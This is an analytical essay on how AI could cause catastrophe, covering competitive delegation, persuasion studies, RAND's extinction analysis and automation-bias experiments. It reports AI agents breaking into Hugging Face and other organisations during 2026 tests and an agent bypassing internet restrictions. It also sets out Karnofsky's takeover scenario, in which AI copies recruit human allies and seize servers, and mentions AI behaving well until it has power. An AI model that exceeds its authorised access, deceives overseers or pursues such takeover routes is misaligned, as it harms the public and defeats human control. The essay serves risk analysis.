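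Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in real history they form movements, go on strike and change the law. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to provoke large conflicts, which might stop or reverse its spread.

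Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* infers a trend from incentives, but the paper also discusses resistance and gives reasons why it might fail. Resistance that succeeded in only one country could also be unhelpful. In the two-player example, a side that keeps humans in control while its rival delegates gets a payoff of 1, and may not stick with that choice for long. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, which would be one way to find out whether the trend is real.

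### When accidents teach caution

An accident can raise people's estimate of *x*, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. Drug companies compete fiercely without a general race to the bottom on safety, which Carlsmith thinks may be because of market forces, regulation and liability.

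But an accident stops the rivals in the example only if it pushes their estimate above 3. If it moves the estimate from 1 to 2, both carry on delegating. Engineers may also fix the visible problem and miss its cause. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who punishes an AI system for lying and so teaches it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems may have fewer visible accidents because they are better at predicting what people will notice, and developers could mistake this for progress. Even if most people learn the lesson, that may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem because many of those responsible gain from continuing.

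People should learn caution from accidents best when the accidents are small, frequent and easy to trace, and when a regulator can make every competitor apply the lesson. Civil aviation meets these conditions fairly well, but a false alarm in a secret military network meets almost none of them. If a country automated nuclear retaliation, there might be no chance to try again after the first failure.

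### When delegation can be reversed

Handing control to software is easy to reverse if the people who used to do the work are still there. A plant can switch off its software at any time if it keeps its operators and has them run the plant by hand one weekend a month, but not if it dismissed them five years ago, even if its rules allow human override. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the loss of skilled people can begin before the machine arrives, because people stop training for jobs they expect to be automated. Standby operators also cost money, so the pressure to cut costs that led to the delegation will tend to remove them as well.

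It is also harder to switch off a machine that people depend on to run all the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that once AI systems are part of a power grid, people may resist an easy way to switch them off, because it would make the grid less reliable.

Competition can stop people from taking back control even when doing so is technically simple. If both rivals in the example have delegated and *x* is 1, a side that goes back to human decisions while the other doesn't drops from 3 to 1. If both went back together, each would rise from 3 to 5. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence they foresee "effectively irreversible". That description seems too strong for a single delegation by a firm that has kept its staff, but it's more plausible for thousands of delegations that depend on one another, in countries that don't trust each other.

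### When rivals can agree limits

In this example, rivals who meet only once have no reason to keep a promise, but they may have one if the contest is repeated. Suppose *x* is 1, each side can see after every round whether the other delegated, and each responds to cheating by delegating from then on. A side that cheats gains 2 in the first round (7 instead of 5) and loses 2 in every later round (3 instead of 5). Cheating brings no net gain on average if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, that chance has to be at least 71%.

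An agreement to keep people in control needs quick detection of cheating, which is hard with software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but whether a program waits for a person's approval may be a setting that someone can change in minutes. The sides must also believe that the contest will go on, because if the first to build very advanced AI wins everything, nobody can punish a cheat later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this winner-takes-all picture, arguing that a winner whose AI did what it was told would still face other catastrophic risks, including misuse and a gradual loss of control through reliance on AI.

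The more parties there are, the harder it is for all of them to hold back. If each of ten countries is 90% likely to hold back, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. Still, Carlsmith notes that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that scientists have left human cloning alone mainly for ethical reasons.

The group behind *AI 2027* has since published a more hopeful proposal, Plan A. It centres on a joint system of AI regulation with China, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by Scott Alexander, who helped write both *AI 2027* and the plan. In the plan, the US government seeks this system after realising that it has no control over events while the race continues.

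In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and the United States refuses because it's ahead. In the two-player example, a side that expects to take 8 of the prize even when both delegate would also refuse a treaty at *x* = 1, because it gets 6 from the race and 5 from the treaty. It would sign if it thought *x* was above 1.5.

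## The case that catastrophe does not require a grant of control

A treaty between rivals could limit what they allow their AI systems to do, but it might do little to stop an AI system that acts without permission. Some writers argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe even if every government and company refused to give it control of anything dangerous. It could persuade people to act for it, or break into systems nobody meant it to reach.

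Unauthorised access challenges the sceptics' premise that AI systems control only what people give them. The sceptics also assume, more basically, that an AI system must control a critical system to cause a catastrophe. Persuasion challenges that assumption, because if an AI system talked a general into launching an attack, the general would still control the weapons.

### Working through people and networks

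Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to the book, they answer readers who doubt that software could do much physical harm. They say an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and can get people's help by paying them, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and say a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

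Yudkowsky and Soares's real-life examples are much milder. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to rally them. Something a language model had written also led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI could achieve if it tried. But the people at the parade risked only a wasted evening, and asking a company to bring back a product is very different from helping an AI system to attack somebody.

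The claim that an AI doesn't need a body is less controversial. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a future AI that could direct people, order materials and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems.

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of the argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, whoever built the first one around 2036 could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the same computers. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the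 US armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

People could still switch off the servers, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could use deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or the AI systems could take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From such a base they could develop weapons, or infiltrate other people's computers until they could disable most military equipment.

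Karnofsky thinks we would worry if a huge population of skilled humans on another planet were attacking us over the internet, so we should worry about AI systems too. Unlike those humans, AI systems would need our electricity, which the comparison leaves out, though he grants that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for them. His default scenario also starts with people using AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in weapons, because it is profitable. He thinks a takeover could happen without that, but the scenario is weaker evidence about a world in which people refused to give AI control of anything.

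### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by three researchers at RAND, examines the practical obstacles an AI would face in causing human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they defined extinction as the death of every human being.

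The RAND researchers didn't think an AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by an engineered pandemic, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also considered the deliberate release of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons would make the Earth uninhabitable, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat". They added that it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

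Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would need extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the key physical systems behind the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would need to keep running without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

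Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any of these would fail. He also thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The RAND team didn't assume that an AI could get control only if people granted it, although the second requirement seems to support the view that people can stay safe by refusing to hand over control. According to The Sociable, the team considered three ways in which AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons. Only the first involves a grant of control, because a government would deliberately build AI into its decisions. In the other two, an AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, or it might gain unauthorised control through computer networks if safeguards were weak.

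Extinction is also a much higher threshold than catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed three billion people would count as survivable under RAND's test, although Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic. An AI that wanted power would only have to make people stop resisting, not hunt down the last isolated communities. The fourth requirement is somewhat reassuring while power stations and data centres need human staff, because an AI that planned ahead would wait until it could manage without them. An AI that planned badly, or didn't care about its own survival, might do most of the damage before failing.

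### How well AI systems persuade

Persuasion is the easiest of RAND's requirements to test on ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. They compared the change in agreement with the change after an AI chat about something unrelated.

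| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still won, and the coached debaters drew level only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length.

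Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was giving them false information.

In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

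Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. An AI would probably have to keep talking to somebody to keep them loyal for a year, but an effect that lasted an hour might be enough to get a single decision from an official.

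Giving away 21 pence is very different from opening a valve that could kill people, and the participants had signed up to chat with strangers. But an AI looking for accomplices wouldn't have to persuade the average person. Suppose, for illustration, that it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help. It would have 100 helpers, but if one in 1,000 told the police, there would also be 1,000 reports. A careful AI would therefore approach fewer people, or hire them for jobs that looked harmless without mentioning the purpose.

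A nuclear commander is a harder target than a stranger online, because the AI has to persuade that particular person, who may have advisers and other sources of information. Still, people have acted on false warnings from computers even when nobody was trying to deceive them.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

The evidence on unauthorised access comes partly from AI companies' own tests. The best documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test. The AI agents involved also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Its report was one of two independent accounts published alongside OpenAI's in August,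 according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. The behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings and that its agents had also got into other outside systems. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

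Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that its agents reached a weapon or the controls of an industrial plant in these incidents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The agents lacked at least two of RAND's four requirements, since they had no objective of causing extinction and couldn't have kept running without people. But the incidents showed that AI systems can get into computers nobody gave them access to, even for something as trivial as a test score. An AI system might therefore seek access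 it shouldn't have without any wish for power.

### The pauses that followed

Both companies scaled back what they had allowed their systems to do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

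On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

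The pauses are evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some losses by pausing, after incidents that had killed nobody. They compete fiercely, and a simple reading of the two-player example would suggest that neither could risk stopping. It probably helped that both had been embarrassed at about the same time, so neither was holding back alone.

But OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run, so the first pause hadn't solved the problem. The companies could also stop these systems easily because they owned the computers. They would have had much more trouble with the kind of AI Karnofsky describes, running on servers its human allies had rented.

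### Adding up the risks

A made-up example shows how much refusing to hand over control might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that over some period an AI system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe with control that people gave it, a 2% chance of causing one by persuasion, and a 2% chance of causing one by unauthorised access. If the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 93.2%, so the total risk is about 6.8%.

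If people refuse to give AI systems control, and also don't lose it gradually, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. That refusal is well worth making because it removes about two fifths of the risk, but most of the risk remains.

These figures depend on the assumption that the risks are independent. An AI system with few permissions has fewer people to talk to and fewer computers to start from. If refusing control also halved the other two risks, to 1% each, only about 2% would remain. But an AI that wanted control and couldn't get it openly might try harder to get it by other means. If that raised the other two risks to 3% each, about 5.9% would remain, and the refusal would have achieved little. The 2026 incidents seem closer to the first case. OpenAI had given its agents software tools and a test about breaking into computers, and with fewer permissions the agents would probably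 have done less.

### Isolation and physical safeguards

The main objection to this case is that dangerous systems have safeguards that don't depend on their operators' willpower. Armed forces isolate nuclear command systems from the public internet. Many plants have interlocks, devices that stop a process when it becomes dangerous, whatever the control software does. An AI that broke into every office computer at a chemical company might still be unable to cause an explosion. RAND researchers who studied robots argued more cautiously that existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk if people applied it properly. They also warned that a single software update might put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control.

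The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, opposes giving computers the ability to launch nuclear weapons. But it doesn't rely on refusal alone, and also wants safeguards that prevent an AI from impersonating the people who give launch orders.

Those who still worry can reply that staff and contractors have to update isolated computers and can carry something harmful in with them. The Stuxnet attack, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. The attack is widely attributed to the United States and Israel and took great skill and preparation, so it also shows that isolation gives considerable protection. If Karnofsky is right about the number of skilled AI workers that a single company could run, such an attack could become much easier. The OpenAI agents also got out of an environment that was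 supposed to be isolated, although a test environment that shares infrastructure with other systems is a much weaker barrier than having no connection.

Safeguards on existing weapons and plants also do not stop an AI from getting people to build new weapons elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's laboratory assistants could do their work without access to a missile or a power station, but they would need materials, equipment and time, and a supplier or a colleague might notice what they were doing.

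An interlock can stop a dangerous command whoever gives it, but many military systems must carry out an authorised order. The usual protection is to require two people to agree. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them, and they judge independently, it has a 1% chance of persuading both. If both look at the same false data, its chance of persuading both could be close to 10%. The second person therefore helps most when he or she has a separate way to check.

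## How far people follow a computer's advice in experiments

A second person with a separate way to check can protect a weapon or a plant only if they are willing to overrule the machine. Sceptics about AI catastrophe assume that the people in charge would be willing, while those who expect control to drift to AI assume that they often wouldn't. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, with widely varying results. In one experiment, three quarters of pilots followed a computer's bad advice, while in another, military cadets followed bad advice only about 8% of the time.

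Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a person must approve each one. Reviewers who accept 75% of the wrong recommendations would let 75 mistakes through, while reviewers who accept 8% would let through eight.

Following a machine isn't always an error, though. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, a machine does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the machine will be right in 89% of those. A person who can't tell when the machine is wrong will be right most often by always deferring to it. This isn't automation bias, because the evidence supports deferring, but the person's veto then catches none of the machine's mistakes.

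### Pilots, students and a robot in a fire

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues put pilots in a simulator and staged an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly told the pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

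Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a similar test with students in 1999. The students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and some of them had an automated aid that was usually right. Every student also had instruments that never failed, so nobody needed the aid. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't report, and they followed its instructions even when the reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

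Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways people can go wrong in such cases. In weak automation bias, people never look at the evidence against the machine's advice, although they easily could. In strong automation bias, they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display or another minute might help a pilot who didn't look at the other instruments, but neither would do much for one who looked and still believed the computer.

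Researchers disagree about whether people follow a computer's advice more often to save effort or because they believe computers make better decisions. Skitka and her colleagues argued in 2000 that people mostly do it to save effort. They found only a weak link between that belief and following bad advice, although in their earlier work the belief had strongly predicted who would comply. They attributed the difference to how hard it was to get information other than the computer's advice. Belief in the computer mattered most when that information was in plain view, while attention and effort mattered more when people had to look for it.

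In 2016 Paul Robinette and his colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room in an office building. For half of them, the robot went to the wrong place first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, including those who had just seen it go wrong. The experiment was small, and some participants may have guessed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger.

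Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research up to 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they covered aviation, medicine and military work and explained both automation bias and complacency by how people divide their attention. Jovchevski and colleagues add that, in this review, bias tended to rise when the machine recommended a specific action instead of only helping with analysis, and when it didn't show a confidence level for each case. Workload, time limits and personal accountability also affected bias. A missile warning that comes with a recommended response has several of these features.

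Expertise gives only partial protection against a computer's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were more likely to follow the computer. In a later study by Mosier's group, however, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation didn't report.

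### When people reject good advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, known as algorithm aversion. The classic evidence is a 2015 study in which Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and let them choose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat human forecasters. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

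In 2019, Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported that ordinary people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told the same advice came from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation" and found it in tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. The preference shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts in their national security work relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

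Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, and Logg's mostly hadn't. Dietvorst's participants could also rely on their own judgment instead of the model's, whereas Logg's main comparison was between a machine and other people. People seem to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's, but to prefer their own once they have seen the algorithm make mistakes.

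Neither tendency makes people a good check on a machine. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. They fell short mainly when the task was to make a decision and when the AI alone was better than people alone. Someone who always deferred to a better AI would have matched it, so people must have overruled it at the wrong times. When people alone were better than the AI, the pairs tended to do better than either alone.

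The choice of participants may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't gave experts a task from their own field. Many of the nine that did used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer, for example when judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. The few that tested experts on realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias. The behaviour of an online worker who clicks "accept" to finish sooner is weak evidence of how an officer would act when a life depends on the decision, although it may be some evidence of how a bored officer would act on a night shift.

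### Advice from language models

Unlike the older aids, language models explain their advice in fluent prose. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a language model's analysis and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Their confidence in their answers stayed the same in 59.0% of cases, rose in 35.9% and fell in only 5.1%, although more than four in ten of the final answers were still wrong.

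People's opinions of an AI adviser don't always affect what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person, or without discussing it at all. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but gave about the same amount in all three groups. An AI did raise donations in Hackenburg's experiment, but it was trying to persuade people to give rather than advise them.

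### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Military experiments are closer to the question of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the real rounds, they answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

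People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. How often they switched after advice from the AI depended on how much they knew about AI, though not in a straight line:

| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
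| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it about as much as they should. How often people switched their answers isn't enough to establish the last part. A switch may correct a mistake or introduce one, so a low rate of switching could also mean that people are rejecting good advice. There is better evidence from participants who had done badly during practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70%.

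Participants' confidence in their own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong later switched to the AI's answer over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while guessing would average 2.5. Most people therefore had little reason to trust their own judgment, and it's perhaps surprising that they didn't switch more often.

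In 2025 the same group gave the test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

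These percentages understate how often people deferred to a mistaken AI, because they are shares of all the rounds in the comparison, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice. The cadets also switched more often when the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it hadn't (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

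Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion seems poorly supported. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the comparison also suggests this. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The comparison contains 1,592, but there should be far fewer if it covered only disagreements, as Kahn and colleagues describe it.

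Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the cadets' training, which includes courses on working with AI, caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets also got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. An experiment that gave the training to a random half of a group could show whether the training was the cause. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

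### Decisions to shoot

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and his colleagues found far more deference. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, then had to recall how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire a missile at that target. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. They didn't know that its responses were random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

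Australian researchers got nearly the opposite result when they tested 81 trainee officers in 2024 (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues, watched 12 short films in which a stranger took out a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

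The labels made no statistically significant difference. In the clear films, trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the films had been too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group, but again found no significant effect. The second group had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

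Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, conclude that the trainees relied on what they saw and gave the labels little weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it. A soldier who ignores the AI keeps real authority over whether to shoot, but he can still misjudge what he sees. In one clear version of the scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the stranger carried a rifle and 32% when he carried an unusually shaped camera. Many trainees would have shot a man who was holding a camera, and a correct label apparently did little to stop them.

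The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. It describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

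Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, but more detailed information closed the gap. He says the study found no evidence of automation bias, and that legal scholars often assume such bias without evidence. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

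This is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't trust a machine more than they trust an intelligence officer. It is weaker evidence that they don't trust the machine too much. Suppose officers approve 80% of the bad strikes that a colleague recommends and 70% of the bad strikes that a machine recommends (the numbers are invented). They show algorithm aversion by this measure, but they still approve most of the machine's bad strikes. To rule out automation bias in the ordinary sense, an experiment has to include recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how often people accept them.

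### What may explain the differences

Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people can check the answer. People deferred most in Holbrook's experiment, where they relied on a fading memory of a picture. They deferred least in the Australian study, where the stranger was on the screen in front of them, and in the West Point comparison, which used only rounds with enough of the aircraft in view. If so, people are most likely to follow a machine when they see nothing except its output, like the head of government who receives a missile warning. The 1992 pilots fit this explanation less well, because most of them complied even though they had other instruments, but they had to read those instruments during a fire.

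Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's advice may also matter. In Holbrook's experiment and both aircraft studies, they answered first, a step that reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Real systems often show the recommendation first, so people may rely on it more at work than they did in the aircraft studies. A control room could have operators answer first, though this would take some time.

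Higher stakes make people more careful in some experiments and not in others. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant to follow the machine when more bystanders were at risk, but Holbrook's participants let a robot reverse imaginary decisions to kill. One possible explanation is that high stakes make people look for reassurance. They rely on their own evidence when it is good, but without it, the machine's apparent confidence may be the only reassurance available.

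Time pressure probably increases deference, though these experiments can't isolate its effect. In the nine-country survey, people switched roughly three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time and saw less of the aircraft, so either could be the reason.

A machine's track record can make people rely on it less or more. Dietvorst's participants lost faith after seeing mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People stay alert when an aid often makes small mistakes, but stop checking after a long run without any. They are therefore less likely to catch the rare mistake of an excellent system. The danger is greater if the system behaves well on purpose until it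 has power.

Explanations can also help or harm. They let Israeli personnel treat the machine more like a human analyst, which is useful if its recommendations are sound and dangerous if they aren't. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, an officer can check a list of the three photographs behind a recommendation, but a fluent paragraph about why the target is probably hostile may just be persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* also mentions recent work in which people who received fluent help felt that they understood a lot but learned the least.

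These conditions could guide the design of a human check. Jovchevski and colleagues want decision-support systems to include deliberate friction, such as prompts that make operators reflect on their reasons or show them evidence against the recommendation. This takes time, so a government under pressure to act faster than its rival will be tempted to remove it.

### What people say they would allow

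Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that, when asked in the abstract, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected even when the decision turned out well, and said this was partly because a machine can't fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only advised and a human decided.

If the public forbids machines to decide but welcomes their advice, people keep formal authority but may still lose real authority, since the pilots, the students and the drone operators all had the final decision too. Singer expects an outcry if a president handed the nuclear button to an AI, which is believable, but there might be no outcry at all if the AI only advised the president.

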